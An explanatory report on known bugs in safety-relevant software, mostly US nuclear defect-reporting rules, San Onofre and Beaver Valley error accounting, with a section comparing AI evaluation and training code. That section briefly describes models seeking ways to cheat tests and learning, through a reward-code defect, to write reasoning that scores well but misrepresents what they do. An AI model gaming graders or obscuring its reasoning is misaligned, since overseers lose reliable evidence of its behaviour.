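# Known bugs in safety-relevant software: disclosure, continued use and retirement

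## What a known defect is, and what may be owed once it is known

Safety-relevant software is any program that people rely on to control a hazard. It may run equipment directly or only supply a number that someone uses to decide whether the equipment is safe. A known defect in such a program is an error that its maker or a user has identified, whether or not anyone has fixed it. Discovering a defect raises the questions of whom to tell, whether to keep using the program while the defect remains, and what to do about the results it has already produced.

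Institutions define safety software differently. Berkeley Lab's *Safety Software Quality Assurance Requirements*, the policy of a United States national laboratory, covers software "whose degradation can have a direct effect on human safety". *Quality Assurance*, an August 2026 order from the Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for that laboratory and for the country's nuclear weapons sites, covers at a minimum any program that an approved safety or hazard analysis cites. The difference matters for programs that calculate but don't control anything. A wrong temperature estimate injures nobody by itself, but if the safety analysis relies on it, the program that produced it falls under the DOE order.

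### Software that controls, calculates, measures or trains

Control software operates a machine, for example by opening a relief valve or setting the rate of a drug pump. When it fails, the machine does the wrong thing, often immediately. DOE's *Safety Software Guide* (2005), a non-binding companion to an earlier version of the order, distinguishes this software from the programs engineers use to design and analyse nuclear facilities.

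Those design and analysis programs are called analysis codes, where "code" means a whole program. Their results support a claim that something is safe, usually in a document that a regulator reads, but the codes themselves do not control anything. British inspectors work from *Assurance of validity of data and models*, an Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide that covers everything from complex computer codes to spreadsheets and hand calculations. A separate guide covers control software.

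United States nuclear rules use a wider term, "evaluation model". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* define it as the whole framework for calculating a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor escapes. The framework includes the programs, the assumptions, the parameter values and the procedures for handling input and output. Among other results, the calculation gives the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature that the metal tubes around the fuel would reach, which must not exceed 2,200 °F. Operators cannot check this figure by staging such an accident in a working reactor, so they rely heavily on the code. Advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, warned that poorly understood uncertainties in code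 predictions could compromise safety without anyone realising it.

AI developers depend on two kinds of program that only partly fit this picture. Evaluation code consists of the tasks, scoring programs and test environments that measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Like an analysis code, it produces numbers that support a safety claim. Training code produces the model itself, so an error there can become part of the product.

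### How AI developers score and train models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. Evaluation code sends each task to the model, collects the output and passes it to a grader. The grader may compare the output with an answer key, run tests on a program the model has written, or have another language model mark it against written criteria. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right, though evaluators sometimes allow several attempts per task and count one success as enough. A fault at any step alters the score. For example, the answer key may have a wrong entry, the grader may reject a correct answer because of its formatting, or the test environment may be missing a file. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, adds faults outside the scoring program, such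 as a provider running the model in a degraded state. All of these faults can go unnoticed in a total score, so the network advises evaluators to read transcripts of failed or odd-looking runs.

Training also uses scores, but there the score changes the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, reward code scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. Researchers read this text for signs of what the model is doing, such as looking for a way to cheat on a test. If the reward code scores only the final answer, training does not directly reward reasoning that looks good. But AI developers have found a defect in their own training code that let the grader see the reasoning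 as well. When this happens, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a high score, and the text may become worse evidence of what the model is doing. Correcting the reward code does not change a model that has already finished training.

### Errors, inputs, omissions and limits

A coding error, such as a wrong sign or a miscopied formula, makes a program calculate something other than what its designers intended. Verification is the search for such errors. It does not catch a missing physical effect, because the program matches its specification and the specification itself omits something that happens in the real plant. Validation, the comparison of results with experiments, plant data or other evidence, is more likely to expose the omission. ONR considers validation harder than verification and directs most of its inspectors' attention to it.

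A program with no defects can still give a wrong result if its input is wrong. An engineer who mistypes the thickness of a pipe affects only that calculation, but a wrong value in a data table that the maker ships with the program affects everyone who uses the table. The reactor-cooling rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a licensee to estimate the effect of errors both in the evaluation model and in how it was applied, so a sound program does not excuse the licensee from making the estimate.

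A documented limitation is a condition for which the maker has stated that the program is unfit. A user who avoids that condition has no defect to deal with. ONR expects the documentation to set out these limits and expects anyone who extrapolates beyond them to justify doing so. The category is open to abuse, since a maker who discovers an error can describe it as a limitation in the next manual. That may be a fair warning to future users, but it does not help anyone who ran the same case before the manual changed.

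The legal definition of "defect" can be narrower than the ordinary one. Part 21, the rule in the United States Code of Federal Regulations on reporting defects at nuclear facilities, applies the term chiefly to a deviation in a delivered safety component that, on evaluation, could create a substantial safety hazard. A known, uncorrected error is therefore not necessarily a defect under Part 21.

### Margin, and the direction of an error

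The size of an error means little unless its direction is also known. Margin is the distance between a calculated value and the limit it must not cross. A non-conservative error makes the system look safer than it is, so some of the apparent margin does not exist. A conservative error makes the system look less safe than it is, which usually leads to extra expense or lost output.

These labels apply to an error in a particular calculation and can reverse in another. ONR tells its inspectors to be wary of blanket statements that an assumption about plant performance is conservative, because the assumption may be conservative under some conditions and not others. Similarly, an AI benchmark grader that rejects correct answers lowers a model's score, which makes the model look safer than it is on a test of whether it can write malicious software, but more dangerous than it is on a test of whether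 it refuses harmful requests.

### Notification, documentation, restriction and retirement

Once someone identifies a defect, up to four duties may follow. These are legal requirements in some fields and advice or custom in others.

Notification means telling the people who need to know: users, customers, a regulator and sometimes the public. DOE's guide recommends telling all users about an error so they can determine whether it affects decisions about the safety of their facilities. The reactor-cooling rule requires licensees to report the nature of each error that affects the temperature calculation, along with its estimated effect, within 30 days if the effect is significant and at least once a year otherwise. Notifying users depends on knowing who runs which software, so DOE's 2026 order requires an inventory of safety software.

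Under DOE's guide, an organisation first needs a way to decide whether a reported problem is a defect, because some reports turn out to be misunderstandings. If the problem is a defect, the written record should link the error to the relevant part of the software and describe how it could affect past, present and future work. NAAIMES recommends version labels in which the last number changes with each bug fix, so that a reader can trace any result to the exact code that produced it.

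Restriction limits how people may use the defective software, or a system that depends on it, until the defect is corrected. A maker might forbid one option in the program, or tell users to add a fixed penalty to every result. The NRC's director of reactor regulation may also restrict a reactor's operation if the cooling calculations its owner submitted do not meet the rule.

Retirement ends support for a program or version and prevents its routine use. In Britain, loss of support alone does not require an operator to stop using a code. ONR expects the operator either to justify continued use or to move to a new method and update the safety analysis.

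When a defect is found after results have been issued, their owner can leave them alone, attach a warning, or publish corrected values, which is called restatement. At DOE's own facilities, when an assessment casts doubt on software that earlier safety analyses relied on, staff use the formal "unreviewed safety question" process to check whether a facility is still within the safety analysis that DOE approved. In non-binding guidance, NAAIMES asks AI evaluators to document the issues they find and consider re-running the affected parts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comment from NIST, the United States standards institute, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

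### An invented example

Suppose a program calculates the highest pressure inside a steel vessel during an accident. For one plant it gives 90 units, against a limit of 100. Over the next two years, users find three defects. A coding error in the relief valve formula lets out too much steam, and correcting it adds 6 to the result. A data table supplied with the program makes the steel walls absorb too little heat, and correcting it subtracts 8. The designers also left out a gas that forms at high temperature, and including it adds 7.

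| Latest defect | Corrected estimate | Margin to 100 | Sum of effects, ignoring signs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None yet | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Valve formula (+6) | 96 | 4 | 6 |
| Steel table (−8) | 88 | 12 | 14 |
| Missing gas (+7) | 95 | 5 | 21 |

The table adds the effects together, but they may interact, since a higher pressure could open the valve sooner. Only a new run with all three corrections would give the real figure.

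Someone who watches only the corrected estimate sees it rise to 96, drop to 88 and return to 95, and may conclude that little has happened. The last column adds up the sizes of the errors, whatever their direction. Licensees keep their count this way under the reactor-cooling rule, and a running total above 50 °F is significant even if the errors nearly cancel. If the threshold in the invented case were 10, the total would cross it when the error in the steel table was discovered, just when the plant looks safest, although no single defect or net change is that large.

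The cancellation is unreliable because the valve and steel mistakes offset each other here by luck, and they may not do so at another plant. For example, a second plant might also have started from 90 but have a vessel with concrete walls. Its calculation wouldn't use the steel table, so it would get both increases without the reduction, and its corrected figure would be 103.

Users therefore need to know which versions and options contain each defect, when it matters, and how far and in which direction it moves the result. They can't work out the effect on their own results from a notice that a new version is available. The regulator needs to know which plants are still below the limit, how large each running total has become, and when a proper reanalysis will replace the estimates. For the concrete vessel, it also needs to know what the operator will do straight away.

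The maker has to find out who has the program and what they use it for, because a defect may endanger a different user from the one who reports it. The maker also depends on users to report problems, so neither side can leave defects entirely to the other. ONR holds an operator responsible for how it uses a code in its safety case, even when an outside company wrote the code.

The maker may fix all three defects in an afternoon, but the figure of 90 remains in the first plant's safety analysis, and other users may go on running the old version. The first plant's operator may also have seen 10 units to spare and approved a change that raises the peak pressure by 9. The calculated peak would then have been 99, but with the corrections it is 104. A new release of the program would not lower the pressure, so the operator would have to undo the change or find another way to lower it.

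## 1974 to 1985: when a software error must be reported to the nuclear regulator

In the United States, the duty to report a dangerous error to the nuclear regulator dates from Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the law that created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The duty falls on individual directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, operate or supply components for nuclear facilities. They must notify the NRC immediately if they obtain information "reasonably indicating" that a component has a defect which could create a substantial safety hazard. The same applies to a breach of NRC rules that relates to such a hazard. An officer is exempt only if he or she actually knows that the NRC already has adequate information.

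In 1977 the NRC wrote Part 21 to put Section 206 into practice. The current text, *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* in the eCFR (the federal government's online edition of its regulations), does not mention software. Whether a firm must report a wrong answer from a computer program therefore depends on how the error fits definitions that mostly describe hardware.

### From program error to legal defect

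A "basic component" is a part of the plant that affects one of three safety functions: keeping the reactor's coolant inside its pipes and vessel, shutting the reactor down and keeping it shut down, or preventing or limiting accidents that could expose people off site to radiation. Software falls under this definition because a later clause adds safety-related design, analysis, testing and consulting services associated with the hardware, whoever performs them. Both a pipe and the calculation showing that it is strong enough can therefore be basic components.

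A "deviation" is a departure from the technical requirements in a procurement document, meaning the purchase contract. If the contract requires a program to calculate stresses according to a named engineering standard, and a coding error makes the program do something else, there is a deviation. A deviation is harder to show if the contract specifies little about what the program must calculate.

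A "defect" is usually a deviation in a delivered basic component that, on evaluation, could create a substantial safety hazard. Other kinds of defect don't depend on a purchase contract. A condition involving a basic component is a defect if it could contribute to exceeding a safety limit in the plant's operating licence. An error or omission in a standard reactor design that the NRC has certified or approved is also a defect if it could create a substantial safety hazard.

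A "substantial safety hazard" is a loss of safety function serious enough to cause a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety. NRC staff set numerical guidelines for this in 1977, which NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-52* (1985) repeats. The guidelines include a radiation dose above 25 rem to a worker, or above 0.5 rem to someone in an area open to the public.

Whether a bug is reportable depends on its possible consequences for the plant as well as on the program itself. Suppose a consultant uses a faulty program to check that a cooling pipe would survive an earthquake. The contract required a standard formula and the program implemented it incorrectly, so there is a deviation. The consultant repeats the calculation correctly. If the stress is still well below the limit, there is no defect, and the consultant only has to keep the evaluation on file for five years. If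 the corrected stress shows that the pipe could break and leave the reactor without cooling, the same coding error is a defect.

### The time limits

Each step of the procedure has its own limit, which eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* gives in full.

| Step | Time allowed | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard | As soon as practicable, at most 60 days | Discovery |
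| Send the NRC a written interim report, if the evaluation is unfinished | 60 days | Discovery |
| Inform a director or responsible officer of a defect | 5 working days | End of the evaluation |
| Give the NRC a first notice, by fax or telephone | 2 days | The officer receiving the information |
| Send the NRC a written report | 30 days | The officer receiving the information |

"Discovery" here means the completion of the document that first identifies a deviation possibly linked to a substantial safety hazard. If a puzzled user emails about a problem, the time limit does not start until someone has written the problem up.

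A firm that used all the time allowed would give its first notice about 69 days after discovery and send its written report after about 97 days. The statute requires officers to notify the regulator "immediately", which is compatible with this delay if an officer has nothing to report until the evaluation has shown a defect. But during those weeks customers may keep using the program, and §21.21 does not require a supplier doing its own evaluation to warn them.

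A difficult evaluation can run well past the first 60 days as long as the NRC knows about it. An interim report should describe the deviation and state when the evaluation will end, but the rule sets no latest end date.

The written report describes the defect, the hazard it could create, the date the firm learned of it, and the corrective action, including who is responsible for that action and how long it will take. It also includes any advice the firm has given or will give to purchasers. For a defective component, the report must give the number and location of all units in use or on order, as far as the firm knows. For software, this is close to a list of the plants that rely on the program. Suppliers must keep records of purchasers for ten years after delivery. These records help, but they do not show which calculations a customer ran.

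The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 21*, which justifies the rule's paperwork to the White House budget office, says staff need the two-day and 30-day notices to work out whether other plants have the same problem and warn them. About 2,000 organisations fall under the rule, but the NRC expected only 43 reports a year from all of them, based on figures from 2019 to 2021. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, counted about 53 a year on the NRC's website, but the NRC replied that the website also includes reports filed voluntarily or under other rules.

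Neither number measures how many errors firms find. An officer who knows that someone else has already notified the NRC in writing need not do so too, and the operator of a working plant can meet its Part 21 duty by reporting under the ordinary rules for plant events. A firm that finds within the 60 days that an error is harmless need not report it. However, the NRC's count includes interim reports on deviations that firms were still evaluating.

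### When the supplier cannot judge the hazard

The maker of an analysis program often cannot evaluate the hazard from a bug, because it knows what the bug does to a formula but not how thick a customer's pipes are or how close their stresses come to the limit. If a supplier of basic components decides that it cannot evaluate a deviation, it must inform the purchasers or affected licensees within five working days. They must then evaluate the deviation themselves under the same procedure.

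The NRC chose five days to give the plants time for their work, and it regards the arrangement as a relief for small suppliers. The supplier does not have to tell the NRC anything at this stage. But the five days start only when the supplier decides it cannot do the evaluation, and it could spend much of its own 60 days reaching that decision.

A director or officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to give the required notice faces a civil penalty under the Atomic Energy Act. The internal five-day step is therefore important, because an officer whose staff never told him about a defect can't knowingly fail to report it. The standard is stricter for licence holders and applicants, who can face a civil penalty for any failure to notify the NRC or otherwise comply with Part 21. Wilful violations can also be crimes. The penalty amounts are set in the Act, not in Part 21.

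### A tenfold error at San Onofre

By 1985 the industry seemed to understand that it had to report errors that made a plant's design look safer than it was. But NRC staff found that some operators thought they did not have to report errors in programs that estimate how much radiation people outside the plant would receive. The question came up because of an error at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California.

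During an emergency exercise there, the operator and the NRC's regional office each calculated the doses that people off site would receive. Both used the same inputs for the radioactive release and the weather, but the operator's doses were about ten times higher.

The gap did not prove that either program was wrong. There was no standard program for the job, and according to the NRC notice, two programs without errors can give very different doses because they rest on different assumptions. But the gap was large enough to make the operator check its own software, which was supplied by Nuclear Data, Inc. The operator found errors in several programs, including DISP, the main program for calculating how a release spreads and thins out in the air. DISP underestimated the dilution, so it overestimated how radioactive the air reaching people would be.

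The comparison worked because the regulator used its own method to calculate the answer. If both sides had used DISP, their results would have agreed and the comparison would have revealed no error.

The operator corrected the errors with Nuclear Data and told other plants through an electronic message service run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The NRC then sent its notice on 10 July 1985 to every plant with an operating licence or construction permit, in case any had missed the message. It expected them to check whether the problem applied to them but required no action or reply. The plant had also used the faulty programs to estimate doses from routine operation, and the notice contains no record of those estimates being corrected.

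NRC staff considered that computer codes can in general be basic components, so errors in them can be reportable. This view is persuasive because the definition of a basic component expressly includes safety-related analysis. However, the notice imposed no requirements, and under Part 21 only a written interpretation by the NRC's General Counsel binds the agency.

### Why the direction of the error decided the case

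The San Onofre error was not reportable because it overstated the doses, which was very unlikely to expose anyone to more radiation than the guidelines allowed. An underestimate of similar size "would certainly be reportable", the staff said, because officials who saw a falsely low dose might delay an evacuation or decide against one, leaving people in the path of the release.

This makes sense if radiation is the only harm that counts. But the same notice acknowledges that a substantial error in either direction could lead to the wrong protective action, and that unnecessary protective action can cause harm unrelated to radiation. People can die in road accidents during an unnecessary evacuation, and moving hospital patients is dangerous.

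NRC staff answered part of this worry by arguing that nobody was likely to order an evacuation on the operator's figure alone. In an emergency, officials decide mainly on the condition of the plant, and local and federal authorities review the situation and make their own dose estimates. That is reasonable, but the same checks would apply to an underestimate, which the staff would still have treated as reportable, so these checks can't explain why the two cases should be treated differently.

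The difference arises because the staff measured a substantial safety hazard in rem, and an unnecessary evacuation does not give anyone a dose of radiation. The definition in Part 21 is broader, since it refers to public health and safety, and the guidelines describe their dose figures as criteria from a radiological perspective. The rule as written could therefore be read to cover a large overestimate. The staff chose not to read it that way, and asked operators and vendors to keep sharing information about such errors voluntarily.

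Whether an error is conservative also depends on how the program is used. DISP made a given release look about ten times worse for people downwind because it assumed too little dilution. If a team used the same program to estimate a plant's release from radioactivity measured downwind, its estimate would be about a tenth of the real size. The notice describes no such use at San Onofre, but a vendor who classes an error as conservative, and therefore not reportable, is assuming that it knows how every customer uses the program. The reactor-cooling rule avoids this problem for accident codes because its annual and 30-day reports count errors in both directions.

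### Commercial software and the gap in the rule

Part 21 requires every contract for a basic component to state that the rule applies, so suppliers know their duties when they sign. Suppliers of "commercial-grade items" are exempt. For most plants, these are items that affect a safety function but were not designed and manufactured as basic components, which requires a nuclear quality assurance programme. An engineering program on general sale, used by one customer for an office block and by another for a reactor building, would normally be a commercial-grade item.

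The structural engineering software company CSI, for example, sells an error notification service to customers who must comply with Part 21. According to CSI's *Nuclear Compliance*, subscribers receive a customised notice whenever the company finds a qualifying error. The notice describes the error's nature, scope and impact and, where possible, a workaround. Customers may decide for themselves whether the error is safety-related. CSI does not report software errors to the NRC or any other agency.

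This hardly seems evasive, since CSI can't know which of its customers' buildings contain a reactor or how much margin their designs have. Even a nuclear supplier in that position could pass the evaluation on to its customers. But the nuclear supplier must tell the affected customers within five working days, whereas CSI offers the information as a paid service. A plant that uses the program without subscribing may learn of an error late. Without a document identifying the error, there has been no "discovery", so the plant's 60 days have not begun.

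The rule closes this gap through a process called dedication. Before a plant can use a commercial-grade item as a basic component, a "dedicating entity" must establish reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function. This entity may be the manufacturer, the plant's owner or another company. It identifies the item's critical characteristics, the properties that matter for the safety function, and verifies them after delivery by inspection, testing or analysis. It can also survey the supplier, inspect the manufacturer's work or examine the item's past performance. Dedication is complete when the item is designated for use as a basic component. From then on, the dedicating entity must evaluate deviations, report defects and keep records that an inspector can audit.

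Part 21 has no special procedure for dedicating software, so the general one applies. For a pipe-stress program, the critical characteristics might be the accuracy of its results for the kinds of pipe, load and temperature found at the plant. The dedicating entity could check the program's results against problems with known answers. It would also need to specify the exact version tested, because a test of one release is weak evidence about the next.

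This kind of testing can cover only a sample of the cases a program might have to handle. A large program can be right on every test problem and still be wrong for one unusual combination of options, whereas a valve has a limited number of dimensions to measure. The definition of a commercial-grade item also excludes anything that must be inspected during manufacture to verify its critical characteristics. How far a purchaser can verify a program whose source code it may never have seen is a matter of judgement.

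The dedicating entity therefore still depends on the vendor and other users to learn of errors found later, and must then work out what those errors mean for its own plant. The NRC's public list, *Part 21 Reports*, includes examples of plant operators reporting errors in vendors' software. Southern Nuclear, which operates several reactors, filed interim reports in September 2024 and March 2025 on an error in the transient stability program of ETAP, a package for analysing electrical power systems. The operator of Prairie Island in Minnesota filed an interim report on AutoPIPE, a pipe-stress program from Bentley Systems, and closed it in October 2024.

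An interim report shows only that someone is still evaluating a deviation, not that there is a defect. In the list as of June 2026, the latest ETAP entry was an updated interim report from April 2025. Part 21 explicitly allows a commercial vendor to report to the NRC directly, and the NRC will keep the identity of anyone who does so confidential as far as the law permits. The vendor is not required to report, however, and may leave the matter to its customers.

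### The rule in late 2026

Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes Part 53, which the NRC affirmed in March 2026, as a voluntary alternative route to a reactor licence. Its reporting section, eCFR's *Reporting of defects and noncompliance*, places a parallel duty on companies that are building a plant or manufacturing a reactor under Part 53. The time limits are the same as in Part 21, and a company that reports under one rule does not have to report again under the other.

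The Part 53 duty goes further by also requiring the company to report a significant breakdown in its quality assurance programme if the breakdown could have produced a defect in a basic component, whether or not it did. A company that skipped the required checks on an important analysis code might have to report that even if nobody had found a wrong result. Part 53 also requires firms to keep evaluations for at least ten years instead of five, and suppliers to keep lists of their purchasers for 15 years instead of ten.

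The NRC is also revising the older rules. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to rewrite its regulations and issue the final versions within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target to meet that deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

The change most likely to affect defect reporting will miss that date. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a table of the planned rules, lists Part 21 among the regulations covered by a package on reactor licensing and oversight. The NRC released this proposal in September 2026. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026), it would "clarify and update defect and noncompliance reporting requirements", which leaves open whether the time limits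 or definitions would change. The final rule was due on 31 March 2027, according to the September edition of Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). A separate proposal for very small reactors also amends Part 21, with a final version expected in January 2027.

Under one minor change already in effect, the provision that only the General Counsel's written interpretations of Part 21 are binding will expire on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends it. If it expires, the standing of staff guidance such as the San Onofre notice may become less clear.

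The proposals' effect on §50.46, the reactor-cooling rule, is less certain. Several of them amend Part 50, the long set of regulations that includes the rule. Hale's list of ten changes in the September package does not name the cooling rule, but one change reduces routine reporting, which could conceivably include the annual error reports. A larger package from July 2026 contains 17 measures, which cover quality assurance and the use of advanced fuel among other subjects, according to Power Magazine. Changes in either area could affect how operators calculate fuel temperatures without altering their duty to report errors.

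Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the July proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". That conservatism also protects against errors that nobody has found yet, though some of it may be unnecessary. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's schedule listed 26 February 2027 for the final version of the July rule. The NRC has already issued some final rules as part of the rewrite, including one in October 2026 that amends Part 50. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes it as a way for licence applicants to use test data and analyses from government demonstration reactors, and does not mention error reports.

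## 1988 to 2001: running reactors on accident codes with known errors

Under Part 21, a firm that finds an error harmless need not tell the NRC. But under the reactor-cooling rule, §50.46, a plant's owner must estimate the effect of any error that changes the calculated fuel temperature and report it to the NRC, however small the effect is and whether it raises or lowers the temperature. The rule does not require the owner to stop using the faulty programs, or even to rerun them straight away. The owner may add the estimated effect to the old result and continue, as long as the corrected temperature stays within the limit.

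### What an accident calculation involves

Owners must analyse loss-of-coolant accidents for pipe breaks of many sizes, up to a complete severing of the largest cooling pipe. In a large break, the water rushes out and the pressure collapses, but the fuel keeps producing heat through radioactive decay. Emergency systems pump in new water, which fills the bottom of the vessel and then rises through the core, cooling the fuel rods from the bottom up. Until the water reaches them, the upper parts of the rods are cooled by little more than steam and droplets.

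Accident analysis for Beaver Valley, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, relied on a chain of programs from the reactor manufacturer, Westinghouse. For a large break, SATAN calculated the escape of water and the fall in pressure, REFILL calculated the filling of the lower vessel, and BASH calculated the flooding rate, which is how fast water rose through the core. COCO supplied the pressure in the containment building. LOCBART then used the flooding rate to calculate the temperature of the hottest rod. For small breaks, NOTRUMP modeled the reactor system and SBLOCTA modeled the rods. LUCIFER turned the plant's dimensions into input for both kinds of analysis. An error in any program in the chain can affect the calculated temperature of the hottest rod.

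The cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F. The cladding is a zirconium alloy, which reacts with steam to form oxide and hydrogen and gives off heat. The reaction speeds up sharply as the metal gets hotter, so a rod already near the limit can heat itself further. The version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations also caps oxidation at 17% of the cladding's thickness and hydrogen at 1% of what the cladding around the fuel could produce if all of it reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and stay cool in the long term.

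A reactor owner can choose between two kinds of evaluation model. One describes the accident realistically and adds an allowance for uncertainty. The other follows Appendix K, a list of model features that the NRC requires or accepts.

### The 50 °F test

The cooling rule dates from 1974, but the NRC added the test for a significant error in September 1988. The test also applies to deliberate changes in the model.

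Suppose the last full analysis gave a peak temperature of *T*, and that since then the owner has learned of several errors and changes with estimated effects *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on. A positive effect means that correcting the error raises the temperature. The owner needs two totals:

- The corrected temperature is *T* + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ …, with the signs kept. It must be no higher than 2,200 °F.
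- The reporting total is |*d*₁| + |*d*₂| + |*d*₃| …, with the signs dropped. If it is above 50 °F, or if any one effect is, the change or error is significant.

The 30-day report on a significant effect must include the owner's proposed schedule for a new analysis or other action to show that the plant complies. NRC staff then have 60 days to set the schedule, unless the plant already has an NRC-approved scheduling system. If the corrected temperature exceeds the limit, the owner must also report it as a plant event and propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance.

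The two totals serve different purposes. Whether the fuel would stay below 2,200 °F depends on the net effect of the corrections, including those that lower the temperature, so a plant should not count as over the limit because of errors that had made it look too hot. Even when the errors nearly cancel, the reporting total shows how much the owner's figure relies on estimates that the programs have not yet confirmed in one run.

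### Beaver Valley in February 2001

Myers (2001) set out this bookkeeping for both Beaver Valley reactors in *10 CFR 50.46 Report of Changes or Errors in ECCS Evaluation Models*. ECCS stands for emergency core cooling system. Myers was a senior vice president of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran the plant. The table lists every large-break entry with a nonzero effect.

| Entry | Kind | Unit 1 (°F) | Unit 2 (°F) |
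|---|---|---:|---:|
| Steam generator flow area | Assumption | +1 | – |
| Heat stored in structural metal | Error | −25 | – |
| Vessel and steam generator dimensions | Error | −6 | −6 |
| Core pressure | Input error | +73 | – |
| Distribution of power along the fuel | Assumption | +43 | +85 |
| Gap at the hot leg nozzle | Model improvement | −111 | −111 |
| Transfer of fluid conditions between programs | Error | +15 | +15 |
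| Heat transfer at spacer grids | Error | +15 | +15 |
| Reaction of zirconium with steam | Error | +72 | +79 |
| Heat transfer through vapour film | Error | +9 | +9 |
| Wall emissivity in dispersed flow | Error | −12 | −12 |
| Cladding emissivity (new) | Error | +6 | +6 |
| **Net effect** | | **+80** | **+80** |
| **Sum ignoring signs** | | **388** | **338** |
| **Corrected temperature** | | **2,167** | **2,153** |
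| **Margin to 2,200 °F** | | **33** | **47** |

Judging from the corrected figures, the base analyses must have given 2,087 °F for Unit 1 and 2,073 °F for Unit 2. Some older entries have a note instead of a number because a later reanalysis had already incorporated them. In a reanalysis, the owner runs the corrected programs, and the new result replaces the old base analysis and the estimates attached to it.

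The largest programming error at both reactors was in the calculation of the cladding's reaction with steam. LOCBART simulates the accident in small time steps, and a logic error made it perform this calculation three times in each step. When Westinghouse corrected the error, the calculated oxidation fell, but the heat deposited in the cladding rose, which raised the calculated peak temperature by 72 °F at one reactor and 79 °F at the other. The uncorrected code had therefore erred on the safe side for oxidation but understated the peak temperature, which is the only one of the two that counts towards the 50 °F test.

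The new 6 °F entry concerned emissivity, a measure of how readily a surface radiates heat. LOCBART's emissivity values for the cladding were much lower than Westinghouse would expect in this kind of accident. Westinghouse staff reviewed documents from 1970, 1984 and 1991 but could not establish the intended values. They chose 0.7, which a newer Westinghouse program used for a similar purpose.

The 73 °F entry for core pressure came from a wrong value that someone had copied into the input for Unit 1, so Unit 2 was unaffected. The programs were not at fault, but the rule also covers this mistake, as an error in the application of the model.

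How serious a coding error looks is a poor guide to its effect. Westinghouse found a wrong sign in a routine that distributes power inside a fuel pellet, and correcting it changed the temperature by less than 0.1 °F. In the small-break program NOTRUMP, one formula lacked the constant for gravity, but Myers recorded the effect as zero. The equation in the program's documentation lacked the constant too, so checking the code against it would not have revealed the error.

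### The entries that were not bugs

Two of the largest entries record decisions by Westinghouse about how to model the accident. Analysts had traditionally assumed that a fuel rod's power peaks in the middle and falls off evenly towards both ends. Under certain conditions a rod that produces more of its power near the top gets hotter, so Westinghouse began to run extra cases with lopsided power distributions. This added 43 °F at Unit 1 and 85 °F at Unit 2.

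The 111 °F reduction came from modeling the escape of some steam through a gap between the reactor vessel and the core barrel, the cylinder that surrounds the core. The earlier model had ignored this route. Steam trapped above the core slows the water coming up from below, so an extra way out helps cool the fuel. Westinghouse presented the change as a way to offset the effect of the lopsided power distributions, because both effects occur late in the accident. It sent the NRC a description for review in July 1995.

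Unit 1's entry of 1 °F for the steam generators also reflects an assumption about how many tubes an earthquake might crush during the accident. The entry for structural metal is closer to a bug, since the program treated the whole vessel wall as stainless steel when most of it is carbon steel.

The errors alone come to a net +147 °F at Unit 1 and +106 °F at Unit 2, so on balance they had made both reactors look considerably safer than they were. With every entry except the nozzle gap credit included, the totals would have been 2,278 °F and 2,264 °F, both over the limit. The credit may well be sound, since the gap exists and steam would flow through it. But the calculated temperatures stayed within the limit because Westinghouse had found a large improvement that offset the unfavourable corrections.

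The same thing happened in the small-break analysis, where two recorded changes cancelled exactly. Westinghouse had assumed that emergency water pumped into the broken pipe loop would help cool the core, so it thought that leaving this water out of the calculation was pessimistic. When it included the water, NOTRUMP calculated a much higher temperature, and the entry for each reactor is +150 °F. The adjacent entry is −150 °F, for a better model of how steam condenses on the cold emergency water, based on tests in a 1/100-scale rig. According to Westinghouse, the two changes together lowered the temperature slightly, so recording them as equal and opposite was cautious. In a later compilation of its filings, however, it noted that its annual report for 1994 had listed the condensation model before the model was approved.

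### Thirty days for 6 °F, sixteen months for a new analysis

Myers had to report a 6 °F error within 30 days, even though it was far below the 50 °F threshold, because the reporting total for each reactor had passed 50 °F long before and any new error could only increase it. Once a plant's total passes the threshold, every further error that affects the temperature triggers a 30-day report until a reanalysis resets the total.

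Myers (2000) had filed such a report under the same title six months earlier, when Westinghouse found the errors in vapour film heat transfer and wall emissivity. Their effects were +9 and −12 °F, a net change of −3 °F that slightly favoured the plant, but the report was still due within 30 days.

The new analysis was much less urgent. In both reports Myers gave its completion date as June 2002, 16 months after the second report. The plant planned to raise the power of both reactors, which would require another accident analysis, so one done in 2001 for the old power level would soon have been obsolete. The rule allowed this delay because it requires a schedule but sets no deadline. NRC staff decide whether to accept the proposed date and can insist on an earlier one.

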